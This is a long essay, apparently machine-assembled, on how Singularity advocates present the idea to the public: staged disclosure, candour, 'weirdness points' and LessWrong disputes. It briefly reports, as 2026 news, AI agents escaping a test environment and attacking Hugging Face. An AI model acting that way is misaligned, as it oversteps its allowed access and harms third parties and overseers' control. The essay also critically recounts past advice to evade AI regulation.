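# How to talk to the public about the Singularity: hype, speculation, strategic messaging and credibility

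## What the Singularity means and why its presentation is disputed

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world beyond what people today can foresee. Most writers expect this intelligence to be a machine, though a few have suggested it could come from computer networks, links between brains and computers, or improved human brains. People have also made more specific predictions about life after the Singularity, including that humans will copy their minds into computers, stop ageing, or no longer need to work. This speculation appealed early on to transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death.

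Since the late 1990s, people who expect a Singularity have disagreed about how much to tell the public, in what order and in what tone. They disagree because listeners may stop listening to claims this strange, or may believe them and object to a change that would affect religion, work, family and death. Some of the disagreement also comes from the word "Singularity", which people use in at least three senses.

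### Three senses of the word

The earliest sense comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Later writers would call it a superintelligence. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". His claim is about how machine intelligence would grow, and a person can accept it without any view about what daily life would be like afterwards.

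Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made our inability to see past the Singularity central to the idea. In a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. He complained that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) defined the Singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Part of his evidence was that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He could offer only analogies for what would happen a month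 or two after the event, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

Vinge acknowledged that he was not the first to apply the word to human affairs. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote in 1958 that John von Neumann had talked with him about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge, who considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, thought von Neumann was still describing ordinary progress at a faster pace.

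The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil again associated the word with progress. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described a period of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life, from business models to death. He dates his predictions by extrapolating from curves of accelerating change. He expected human-level AI around 2029 and something like a merger of people and computers around 2045, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to pursue the Singularity and later turned to the risks of AI, has sorted believers into three schools along much the same lines.

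The sense of "Singularity" a speaker chooses strongly affects how they can explain it to the public. If Vinge is right, nobody can describe life after the Singularity in detail, so a speaker who tries to do so undercuts the idea. The details are the main appeal of Kurzweil's account, and a speaker who leaves them out can show only a steep curve of technological progress. A speaker who relies on Good can defend the mechanism of an intelligence explosion and then choose how much else to say.

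Vinge did not keep strictly to his own rule that we cannot see past the Singularity. His 1993 paper separates "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind different in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asks whether a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. He complains that most speculation rests on the weak version, but then speculates about the strong one himself. He pictures minds that copy and merge parts of themselves, and people who live so long that they may feel little kinship with the person they started as.

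In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, an online debate about Vinge's idea, one participant thought we could see a little further. Creatures far simpler than humans can predict the human behaviour that matters to their survival, so perhaps people could do the same with posthumans. That seems right for broad claims, such as that selection and competition will continue, but the argument gives much less support to a description of how people will spend their days.

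### Dismissal and backlash

Advocates fear both dismissal, in which the audience stops taking the subject seriously, and backlash, in which the audience takes it seriously and organises against it or the people who promote it.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity* on his blog in June 2025. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) dismissed it as an example of his habit of making pronouncements that often read "like a teenager's first sci-fi novel". Readers who agree have no reason to campaign against the future he describes.

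One example of backlash is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, covered in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would outlaw AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Both versions of the bill went to committee and neither has become law, but the length of the proposed prison terms suggests that the sponsors don't regard superintelligence as science fiction.

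The remedies for dismissal and backlash conflict. To avoid dismissal, a speaker makes the prospect seem real and close by describing a mechanism and citing evidence and respected names. This gives everyone who comes to believe in the prospect and dislikes it a reason to act. A speaker can try to avoid backlash by saying that the change will be slow or pleasant, but the calm tone doesn't fit so large a claim, and listeners suspect a sales pitch. Altman's essay drew that suspicion at *Ars Technica*. It also annoyed the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who already believes superintelligence is coming. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but objected that Altman was trying to convince people everything would be fine when, by default, it would not.

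This is only a tendency. The same message can produce dismissal in one listener and backlash in another, and some messages may produce neither. Some speakers also don't consider backlash a failure. For example, someone who wants superintelligence banned would welcome the Sanders bill.

### Aims and audiences

Whether a message about the Singularity succeeds depends on the speaker's aim. Some speakers want to win support for building an ultraintelligent machine, some want to warn about it, and some want to sell a product or shares. One message can easily combine these aims, and a small cut can change which one it serves. Good opened his paper with a plea to build, claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. His most famous sentence calls that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to explain how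 people can control it. Vinge quotes the sentence with this condition, but a page of Good's quotations at organism.earth leaves it out, which removes the warning and makes the sentence read like an advertisement.

Vinge doesn't fit neatly into any of the aims. He warned that the physical extinction of humanity was possible, but he thought laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. He hoped at most that people might influence the starting conditions. Companies have mixed aims too. A prospectus is meant to sell shares, and the one for AI developer Anthropic's share offering listed "existential risk to humanity" among its risk factors, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

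The audiences differ at least as much as the aims:

- *Recruits* are people who might give years of work or a good deal of money. They choose to read on, and the strangeness may be what attracts them. Even so, Yudkowsky spent several years failing to get people involved before he decided that he had to go back and teach the basics of reasoning first.
- *Scientists* want a mechanism and some way for the claim to turn out wrong. Vinge, who was speaking at a symposium that NASA sponsored, gave them a passage on what the world would look like if no Singularity came: hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s.
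- *Officials* need terms that they can write into a rule. The drafters of the House bill define an advanced AI system by the computing power that went into training it, at least 10²⁵ operations.
- *The general public* mostly hears a sentence or two at second hand, and asks what it means for rent, work and children. Protesters against data centres in 2026, by Tom's Hardware's account, worried mainly about utility bills and noise.

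Speakers cannot count on addressing these groups separately, because published writing reaches people outside its intended audience. A slightly changed version of Vinge's paper appeared in the *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine for general readers, in the same year as the symposium. According to Ars Technica, nearly 600,000 people read Altman's essay, and they almost certainly included some he did not have in mind. If a speaker gives the public a milder version of a claim, the public may still find the stronger one.

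### The vocabulary reaches ordinary politics

Vinge predicted in 1993 that the idea of the Singularity would figure more and more in human affairs until it became commonplace, and that the event itself might still come as a surprise. He was right that the term would become common, but whether the event will happen remains uncertain.

Altman opened his essay, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". "Event horizon" draws on the same black-hole imagery that Vinge used, and "takeoff" is a common term for the start of an intelligence explosion. Altman added that things were so far much less weird than one would expect. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the newsletter Faster, Please, says the persuasion starts with Altman's title, which makes the arrival of superintelligence sound manageable, even mundane.

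By July 2026 Altman was telling a podcast host that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The interview came out days after news that AI agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Elon Musk posted much the same thing. Brian Jackson, an analyst at the Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, saying the agents were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could shut them down. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that in Altman's gradual version, each new capability can count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. That makes the claim very hard to refute. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article also shows how the press mixes different senses of the term. It credits Kurzweil with the idea of a break after which progress becomes impossible to predict. That idea is closer to Vinge's, since Kurzweil published dates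 for his predictions.

The US government then took up a related term. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. A week later Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the phrase, which under the order covers exactly the technologies that the law already calls artificial intelligence (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). On the same day he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of commitments on controls and audits for the most advanced models. *What’s In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) suggests that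 such commitments could in time shape what counts as reasonable conduct even for companies that did not sign. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

China has declined to adopt the new US term. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the White House said the two leaders had agreed on it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Washington calls the talks that the two governments agreed to hold the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. A Chinese spokesman called them the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's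 *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two sides were still using different terms when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the US treasury secretary talks about keeping humans involved in military decisions that "SI" makes, while the Chinese state news agency reports Xi's remarks on keeping "AI" under human control.

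This is awkward for people who want to talk about superintelligence in the older sense. A federal agency now uses the phrase for every AI system. The Sanders bill uses it for a machine that outthinks humanity, so an official who applied the agency's definition would read the bill as a ban on all AI. The phrase has also become partisan. Late in November Trump said that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make it mandatory, without saying for whom. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, replied that he would "immediately disregard" anything said by a person who backed the term, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*. A more careful account of the future would not prevent this kind of dismissal, because it is a response to the speaker's apparent politics.

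### Four positions

Advocates of staged disclosure would give newcomers a milder or vaguer version of the idea and save the radical parts for those who read further. Advocates of full candour want speakers to say everything they believe from the start, however odd it sounds. Others think the priority is to describe a good future that people could hope for, though some of their colleagues would rather not describe the future at all. Sceptics see Singularity talk as hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence, or as a religion in technical language, and think that better presentation would only help it mislead more people.

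## The case for introducing the idea in stages

Yudkowsky (2000) gave an early and detailed argument for staged disclosure in *The Plan to Singularity*, a book-length strategy document. About a tenth of it deals with communication. At the time, he wanted the Singularity to happen as soon as possible. He hoped to build a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and set off an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself. He expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, to produce weapons that could kill everyone, so he wanted AI to come first, by 2010 at the latest.

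Yudkowsky wanted his communication to win supporters and avoid creating opponents, which the project did not yet have. These goals conflict when the same article reaches both a programmer who might help and a politician who might object, so he divided the audience. He thought internet tycoons and programmers should hear the whole idea, while science-fiction fans and readers of the technology magazine *Wired* should come to feel that the Singularity was partly theirs. He worried mainly about how everyone else would react, including chief executives, Greenpeace, television preachers and truck drivers who had lost their jobs.

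He planned to widen the audience over time. He first needed founders, funders, writers and exceptionally good programmers, and he hoped to find them among readers of the technology site Slashdot and of science-fiction magazines. Based on his own website, he guessed that a piece needed at least a thousand readers to produce one useful helper. An audience already at ease with radical technology might produce ten times as many. Once an institute existed to make the idea look respectable, he would try to win over Silicon Valley. He would turn to the general public last, and only if publicity had become unavoidable or the institute could withstand a public controversy.

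### The five shock levels

To decide how much to tell each audience, Yudkowsky used a scale that he had published on a separate web page in 1999. A person's shock level, or SL, is the most radical level of technology they can consider calmly:

- *SL0* covers the technology of everyday life. Yudkowsky put the average person here, along with most journalists and politicians.
- *SL1* covers the frontier of current technology, which in 1999 meant things like virtual reality, and the prospect of living to a hundred. Programmers and early adopters are comfortable with it.
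- *SL2* covers medical immortality, the exploration of space and major genetic engineering. This is the level of the typical science-fiction fan.
- *SL3* covers nanotechnology, AI as capable as a human, and copying minds into computers. Most people at this level are transhumanists.
- *SL4* covers the Singularity itself, with minds vastly greater than ours and the end of life as we know it. Hardly anyone except committed "Singularitarians" is at ease here.

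When someone on a mailing list suggested that New Age believers would score high on the scale, Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that it measured what a person could take in their stride, not what they knew about. He joked that New Agers were at about SL −3, since pyramids could still impress them. But he conceded that nearly everybody had soon come to use the scale to describe what fascinated them. The distinction matters when planning a talk, because an audience that loves hearing about uploaded minds may still be alarmed once it believes somebody is about to make one.

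Yudkowsky's general rule was to avoid jumps of more than two levels where possible, so only people at SL2 or above should get a concrete picture of SL4 in their first encounter with the subject. He was even more cautious about introductory articles. An article for readers at SL1 or SL2 should discuss nanotechnology and AI but leave out the intelligence explosion and the godlike minds he called Powers. It could still explain that nobody knows what a greater intelligence would do. He made an exception for writers with no room to be gradual, who could ask what happens to the speed of computers once AIs are doing the research.

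He wanted this caution because future shock strengthens a reader's reaction, good or bad. A first article therefore needs enough future shock to interest the few people who might help, but any more is a risk. The rule works least well for the general public, who need it most. Yudkowsky admitted that a writer who stays below SL3 can't say much about the Singularity, so the public might have to jump three levels.

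### First-step, second-step and third-step documents

A writer who leaves something out of an article needs another place to put it. Yudkowsky knew that serious journalists regard a partial account, trimmed to make a better impression, as a form of lying. He thought this view would have been hard to dispute in 1990. The web changed his mind, because even a printed article could now give an address where readers would find the rest. He began to think of a "document" as the article together with all the pages a reader was likely to reach from it, and he sorted those pages into three kinds:

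- *First-step documents* reach people who have probably never heard of the Singularity. They include newspaper and magazine articles, television interviews, and any web page that outside sites link to.
- *Second-step documents* are the websites that first-step material refers to. Their readers are people who care enough, or are horrified enough, to follow the link.
- *Third-step documents* are all the other pages on the subject, which long-standing enthusiasts read, along with newcomers who keep following links.

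He counted the plan itself as a third-step document. Another was his *Singularity Analysis* (1998), where he begins by regretting that he is writing for people who know the issues well enough to have taken a position or deliberately declined to take one. He admitted he had not yet rewritten his own sites to fit the scheme.

Yudkowsky also had an emotional reason for staging the idea. He wanted readers to warm to the exciting parts of the Singularity before they read a long discussion of its apparent drawbacks. He recognised that this could look deceptive, but argued that people who care about a goal are better able to accept the risks of pursuing it, and that readers with several documents to hand can second-guess the author's judgement. He objected to using readers' attachment to the goal to persuade them that it carried no risk.

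### Why he expected journalists to quote the conclusion

Yudkowsky warned writers that a reporter might quote any sentence out of context. He had learned this "the hard way" from a friendly author who shared his aims, and he expected hostile authors to be much worse. Journalists tend to quote the last paragraph of an argument because it is short and striking, while the supporting reasoning is spread over the preceding pages. He thought this was why popular authors so often repeat their whole case just before the climax of a chapter.

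Ordinary readers cause a similar problem when they tell their friends about what they have read. A person can follow a careful argument at any shock level while reading it, but can't be expected to memorise it. He concluded that a first-step document should contain only points so simple and harmless that somebody could repeat the highlights in the wrong order without causing panic. He did not want anyone to weaken the fuller documents for fear of misquotation. Reporters could read those too, but he expected the busy and lazy ones to stop at the first step.

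This advice is useful even to a speaker who rejects the rest of the method and wants to hide nothing. Good put the condition about control at the end of his sentence on the last invention, where it is easy to cut off. More people might have quoted it if he had put it first. Yudkowsky also wrote a guide called *Singularity Writing Advice*. *Rhetoric for the Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists it beside standard manuals such as *The Elements of Style*.

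### Invariance under the whole story

Yudkowsky thought that a first-step document should pass an ethical test even if it linked to further reading. He called the test "invariance under the whole story". Under this test, a writer may leave out details, the scale of the change and any concrete picture of it, but the logic and the emotion must stay the same once the reader knows everything, including the benefits, risks, hopes and fears. A reader who later learns the whole story must not feel that the first document was a lie. The writer must also say nothing they don't personally believe, and appeal to no emotion they wouldn't act on themselves.

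His own example concerns a writer who expects minds born from AI to rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule. Suppose this writer tells newcomers only that greater minds will help humanity. One reader may imagine unusually clever scientists and another something much stranger. The vague promise passes the test because, when they later learn what the writer expects, they will conclude that they had pictured it badly rather than that anyone deceived them.

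Now suppose the writer describes a group of people with enhanced intelligence who live on a human scale and help by making scientific advances. This fails because the writer doesn't believe in that future, and a reader who reaches the later documents will realise it. The two stories may express similar hopes, but Yudkowsky held that this doesn't make a concrete contradiction between them acceptable. A writer who did expect the modest version would be free to describe it.

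The test is stricter in one respect than the journalism it was meant to replace, because it covers feelings as well as facts. But it relies on a distinction between scale and structure, and Yudkowsky's own example casts doubt on that distinction. He thought the modest helpers and the planet-building minds brought the same risks and differed only in how much future shock they caused. Yet people could argue with a group of clever scientists or refuse their help, but they could not refuse a mind able to take the planet apart. A reader who welcomed the promise of help while picturing scientists could fairly complain later that they had welcomed something else. To pass the test, the vague promise would have to say that humanity would depend on its helpers' goodwill, which a writer can do in one sentence without mentioning molecules.

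The test also applies to claims about AI and jobs. Workers often hear that AI won't take their job, but a person who uses AI might. A speaker who thinks AI will remain a tool can say this honestly, but one who expects superintelligence within a few years cannot, because such a machine would not need a person to operate it. As with the story of the modest helpers, that speaker would be describing a future they don't believe in, and a worker who later read their other writing would notice.

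A vaguer claim is harder to judge. If the same speaker says that AI will free people from drudgery, the statement is consistent with expecting machines to do all paid work. But it fails because it leaves out the risk that listeners will lose their wages, and the relief they feel depends on not knowing about that risk. The speaker could instead say that AI may end up doing most of the work people are now paid for, and that nobody has settled how those people would get an income. This version still omits the dates and the stranger predictions, but it includes the risk.

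Listeners can't easily apply the test because it depends on what the speaker believes. At best, they can compare what a chief executive tells the public about jobs with what that executive tells investors.

### Weirdness points

A later version of the argument, which applies to unusual ideas in general, comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. In *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely* (posted under the name Peter Hurford), Wildeford (2014) treated strangeness as a budget. He argued that people take odd opinions less seriously, and that one odd thing about a speaker makes the rest of what they say seem odd too. He concluded that speakers should choose the unusual cause that matters most and be conventional about everything else.

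Wildeford gave the example of someone who urges friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen after death and support open borders. The friends will resist all of it, but he guessed that they might accept one of these ideas on its own. He also advised people to dress conventionally, to prefer an ordinary policy when it would do almost as much good as a strange one, and to start with a small request and build up. He suggested that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, might say little about the risks of AI and leave the subject to MIRI. In a forum discussion, *How nervous should we be about talking about/recommending action on AI risk?*, the science journalist Tom Chivers wrote that newcomers to effective altruism already have to accept that giving to a well-known cancer charity is far from the best use of their money, so it was probably wisest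 to take them one step at a time.

Yudkowsky's method leads the reader towards the whole story, while a weirdness budget gives the speaker a reason never to tell it. Leaving things out is often harmless. A malaria campaigner, for example, has no obligation to share their views on open borders. But if a career adviser expects AI to transform or end most careers and doesn't say so, a client who found out later would have good reason to feel misled. Unlike the weirdness budget, the invariance test distinguishes between these cases.

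Wildeford said that the evidence was not strong, and he called for market research into how weird people found each belief. One reply to his post objected that the budget isn't fixed, since an unorthodox opinion can make some people more willing to listen. This applies especially to the wealthy and original thinkers whom a new movement most wants to reach, and whom Yudkowsky had planned to approach first. The same critic worried that people who adjust their beliefs to be more palatable may lose track of what is true. Another commenter, a new member who had always seemed a bit strange, wrote that being disliked had once been a private matter, but that every odd habit now seemed to harm the cause. On this view, people whose looks or neurological differences already set them apart would have spent much of their budget before they spoke.

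Wildeford answered that he had meant the advice for advocacy by people who weren't famous, and that a speaker could earn points as well as spend them. In 2022 he said that readers had taken the post more seriously than he wanted. He thought effective altruism had needed to look normal in 2014 but had enough credibility by 2022 to be weird. He now saw weirdness as an asset that had drawn attention to neglected ideas, such as the risk from AI, which he had once suggested leaving to specialists.

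### What the scale assumes about readers

In both versions, resistance is something to manage. Yudkowsky's scale makes this easy, because its levels run from the average person up to the few who can face the Singularity calmly. He defined it to measure only comfort, and a person can be calm about a prediction they think is false. But under this method, the most radical view counts as the best-informed one. Readers start from a mild version and move towards the author's view, and if their first picture differs from it, they are supposed to decide that they were wrong.

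The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, was more careful when it recommended the scale to its readers. It called the scale, or one like it, a key tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate design of ideas so that they spread, but said it was not endorsing any level as correct. It also suggested that careful wording could move people up the scale, and that Level 4 ideas could be made friendlier to newcomers. If wording alone can move people up the scale, their moving up is poor evidence that they have learned anything.

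A high shock level can also be misleading when people describe only the future they think most likely. Suppose a newcomer gives each of five proposed technologies a 20 per cent chance of arriving this century, while an expert gives one of them 80 per cent and the other four 5 per cent each. The chances add up to 100 per cent in each case, so both expect one technology to arrive on average. But if asked to describe the most likely future, the newcomer will describe a world with none of the technologies, and the expert will describe a world with one. The expert sounds more radical, even though both expect the same amount of change, because each was asked for a single picture of the future.

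Another problem with staged disclosure is that it assumes every well-informed reader will move in the same direction. Readers who know that further reading will make them more confident in the Singularity should already be more confident now. If they don't know which way the reading will push them, some should end up more sceptical than they began. Staged disclosure accounts for readers who stop because they are alarmed, but not for those who read all three kinds of document and calmly conclude that the author is wrong.

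### Search engines and the order of reading

The method also depends on people reading the documents in roughly the right order. Yudkowsky pictured someone who finishes a magazine article, types in the address at the end and follows links from there. Today a reader who sees an unfamiliar name is more likely to search for it, and the most alarming page may come up first. Yudkowsky foresaw that reporters could quote the advanced material. He decided toning it down was pointless, because hostile people would accuse the movement of plotting the end of humanity whatever it admitted. That may be true of determined opponents, but it doesn't help with a curious reader who has no opinion yet.

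The plan shows how badly this can go. In a passage about venture capital, Yudkowsky writes that he and his colleagues are "trying to bring about the end of the human condition". In context, he means that they hope to lift human limits and that profit is a side effect, but quoted in a newspaper, the line would sound like a threat. The plan also specifies which audiences should hear less, and why, so anyone who finds it learns both the radical parts and that its writer had decided they weren't ready for them.

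An article can introduce the idea in stages without giving readers anything to resent later if it ends by saying that there is more to the idea, that much of it is stranger, and where to find it. Yudkowsky noted that publishers disliked such hints because they thought their readers wanted only the illusion of understanding. He also wanted introductory documents to leave out the fact that an organised Singularitarian group existed. That omission is harder to defend, since readers judge an argument partly by who is making it and would probably have wanted to know that the author was recruiting.

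Many readers will never reach the second step. Yudkowsky expected some to stop partway through the article and others to finish it without looking any further. These readers will never see the correction that was supposed to make the first-step document's omissions fair. Those who do read on are mostly people who liked or feared what they saw, so their reactions are poor evidence of how everyone else would have felt.

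### The public's say

The most serious objection is about consent. Yudkowsky thought that if he and his colleagues could reach the Singularity "without it ever becoming a 'public policy' issue", maybe they should. His easiest and safest path included no interference from politicians, no fashionable television programmes about it, and opponents of technology occupied with other worries. The change he was planning would have transformed everyone's life, and most people would have learned of it only afterwards.

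He also advised supporters to resist attempts to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed, if necessary by moving the work to Australia or China. He had once planned to run the final program across many computers on the Internet, but gave this up largely because the exposure would have invited legislation or protest. He argued that the deepest decisions about the AI were engineering questions and that the engineers should make them. He would not leave them to the institute's own board or to a vote, whether of Singularitarians or even of the whole planet.

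He took this position partly because he believed the world was on course for destruction by nanotechnological weapons, and that any delay made this more likely. He distrusted concentrated power, including his own, and thought that turning the design into a political fight would do more harm than the engineers' mistakes. He also doubted that secrecy would last, because somebody else would spread such a powerful idea, so he called the ethics of leaving out "the average guy" "somewhat moot".

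The last point does not show that the public would have a say. People may well hear about the Singularity eventually, but that is too late if others have already made the decision. His appeal to urgency is stronger, since most people would forgive some secrecy from a person who was really saving their lives. But it depends on a forecast about nanotechnology that the public had no chance to examine, and he admitted that he found it hard to visualise the disaster unfolding. Leaving the choice to engineers also concentrates power, since the engineers then hold it.

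A different, modern argument for quiet advocacy is that publicity encourages people to build powerful AI. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a LessWrong discussion of the institute's early strategy, one commenter says there is a strong case that drawing attention to unsafe AI has brought powerful AI closer. The commenter still leans towards publicity, believing that people whose lives are at risk should by default be told. The post's author had urged the institute as early as 2004 to consider devoting more effort to highlighting the dangers.

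Yudkowsky soon declared much of the plan obsolete, though for technical reasons. In a note added after the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he wrote that the institute now meant to build the seed AI with a private research team, so it might not need an AI industry or volunteer programmers. The note doesn't mention the advice on communication. The institute later became more open to publicity, and by August 2011 its *Strategic Plan* (2011) was advertising that *TIME* and *The New York Times* had covered its annual conference.

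Yudkowsky himself later came to oppose building superintelligence at all. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares of MIRI ask governments to stop superintelligence development worldwide. In 2000 he could hope that politicians would never notice the subject, but his current proposal requires them to act on it.

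## The case for saying everything one believes

A speaker who needs politicians to act can't wait for them to follow links to the alarming parts. MIRI now puts its most alarming conclusion in the title of a book. The argument for speaking this plainly is older than the book. One of the first long discussions of it, in August 2010, began with something Yudkowsky had said about himself.

### The 2010 dispute on LessWrong

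In 2010, a graduate student in pure mathematics posted *Existential Risk and Public Relations* on LessWrong under the name multifoliaterose. He wanted more people to think about existential risk, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose its future, but he had come to believe that the Singularity Institute was making people less willing to do so.

He argued that when listeners find a claim incredible, even if it is true, they think less of the speaker and then of whatever else the speaker stands for. The effect is worse if they suspect the speaker of seeking status. It also spreads to people who never heard the claim, because they don't want to be associated with it.

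Multifoliaterose's example was Yudkowsky's answer to a question about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky said that Michael Vassar, the institute's president, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". A colleague would watch for another Eliezer Yudkowsky to take over the project, but Yudkowsky did not yet know of anyone else who could. Most of the clever people multifoliaterose knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and multifoliaterose blamed remarks like this one.

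He concluded that a donation to the institute probably did more harm than good. He noted that Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow there, thought the institute's overall effect on public interest in the subject was positive. He thought that even if Shulman was right, donors should withhold their money and promise it only if the staff took great care not to make claims that people would find incredible.

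The offending claim was about Yudkowsky's importance, and a person can take the Singularity seriously without accepting it. In a sequel, *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), multifoliaterose wrote that nobody could reasonably think himself the most important person in history before he had visibly changed humanity's fate. One commenter answered by splitting the claim into steps. If the world is in danger, a safe superintelligence is possible and would save it, and very few people are working on one, the commenter argued, then anybody who contributes even a little is doing unusually important work. Only the step about contributing concerns the person, and the rest are claims about the world. A speaker could therefore make the whole case for concern and let listeners decide for themselves who matters most.

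### What the replies got right

One reader who watched Yudkowsky's recorded video debates used to hold his breath at hard questions, expecting Yudkowsky to back-pedal. Instead Yudkowsky answered directly and, to the reader's surprise, sounded reasonable. The reader argued that people easily see through hypocrisy and that it harms a speaker more than strangeness does. Yudkowsky replied that he was glad somebody had noticed. But this reader had kept watching, unlike multifoliaterose's mathematicians, and neither his reaction nor theirs shows how an average listener would react.

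A better argument for candour came from a critic. JRMayne, whom multifoliaterose quotes in the sequel, thought Yudkowsky's claims about his own importance were badly mistaken and rated the institute's prospects much lower because of them. He called that "a good thing", since it kept money away from a poor project. He would not donate even if Yudkowsky stopped making such claims, because Yudkowsky would presumably still believe them. Donors who give only on condition of silence will know less about the people they fund.

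Another commenter asked what Yudkowsky should say if a potential donor asked whether the institute's work did more good than anyone else's. Multifoliaterose replied that it was standard practice in public relations to reveal some things only when asked, and that an organisation could make a good case for more funding without claiming to be the most valuable on Earth. He said his real complaint was that the staff made extreme claims without enough evidence. More careful messaging would not have resolved this complaint, which differs from the one in his title.

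Yudkowsky replied that he would rather have a few really good rationalists as allies than many mediocre ones who think "oh, cool" and do nothing. He was concerned with roughly the top 5 per cent of people. He expected little from Congress, whose members had once denounced a proposal for prediction markets as "terror markets". Vassar seems to have gone further. As multifoliaterose understood him, anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting.

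Other commenters pointed out that many people with money and power aren't especially rational, and that the other 95 per cent choose the government. Multifoliaterose added that, in his experience, clever people often weren't open to strange ideas, so selecting for openness would also exclude talented people. Yudkowsky's preference made sense for an institute that hoped to build a safe AI with a small private team, but it makes much less sense for a campaign that needs governments to sign a treaty. People who now argue for candour have had to drop this reply and rely on the others.

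### The critic's second thoughts

Multifoliaterose soon decided that he had communicated badly himself. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, posted on 1 October 2010, he listed eight mistakes. He had begun his series during the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, when its staff were too busy to answer. He had criticised without praising anything, which made readers think he was hostile. He had also written the later posts while angry and made personal remarks before trying anything gentler.

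He had also not shown a draft to any supporter of the institute. When he finally talked at length with Shulman, he learned that he had misread some of the institute's policies and had not known about activities that he considered valuable. Some of what he had told LessWrong was therefore wrong, although he had sincerely believed it.

Multifoliaterose also made the mistake of announcing that he had very little confidence in Yudkowsky's project before he explained why, and readers found the view absurd. This raises a question that recurs in the later debate, whether speakers can honestly change how confident they appear. During the first discussion, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov had told him that a person can't choose how confident to be, and that changing how confident one appears is equivalent to lying. Multifoliaterose disagreed, arguing that a speaker who gives the reasons first will sound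 less certain than one who opens with the conclusion, though neither has said anything false. He seems to be right, provided that the speaker does state the conclusion. This is much milder than staged disclosure, since the listener gets the whole argument in one sitting.

In February 2014 he added notes to the earlier posts. In the note above *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, he wrote that he had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, that his concerns were legitimate but had mattered less than he had thought, and that the criticisms did not apply to MIRI in 2014. He did not withdraw his account of how incredible claims damage a cause.

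A later LessWrong thread, *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, asked how an influential enemy might attack the community. It suggested that the obvious attack would be to call the community a cult that believed in heaven and hell, frightened people into donating and placed itself above mainstream experts. Several of the proposed remedies involved telling outsiders more: the institute could make its accounts easy to find, explain what it needed money for and pay independent experts to review its work. One commenter observed that, after ten years, a visitor looking for the institute's accomplishments would not find a single article in a peer-reviewed journal. The same visitor would have to read hundreds of pages across two websites to follow one argument. Outsiders therefore had no practical way to check the institute's thinking, even though it had hidden very little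 of it.

### Candour as a campaign

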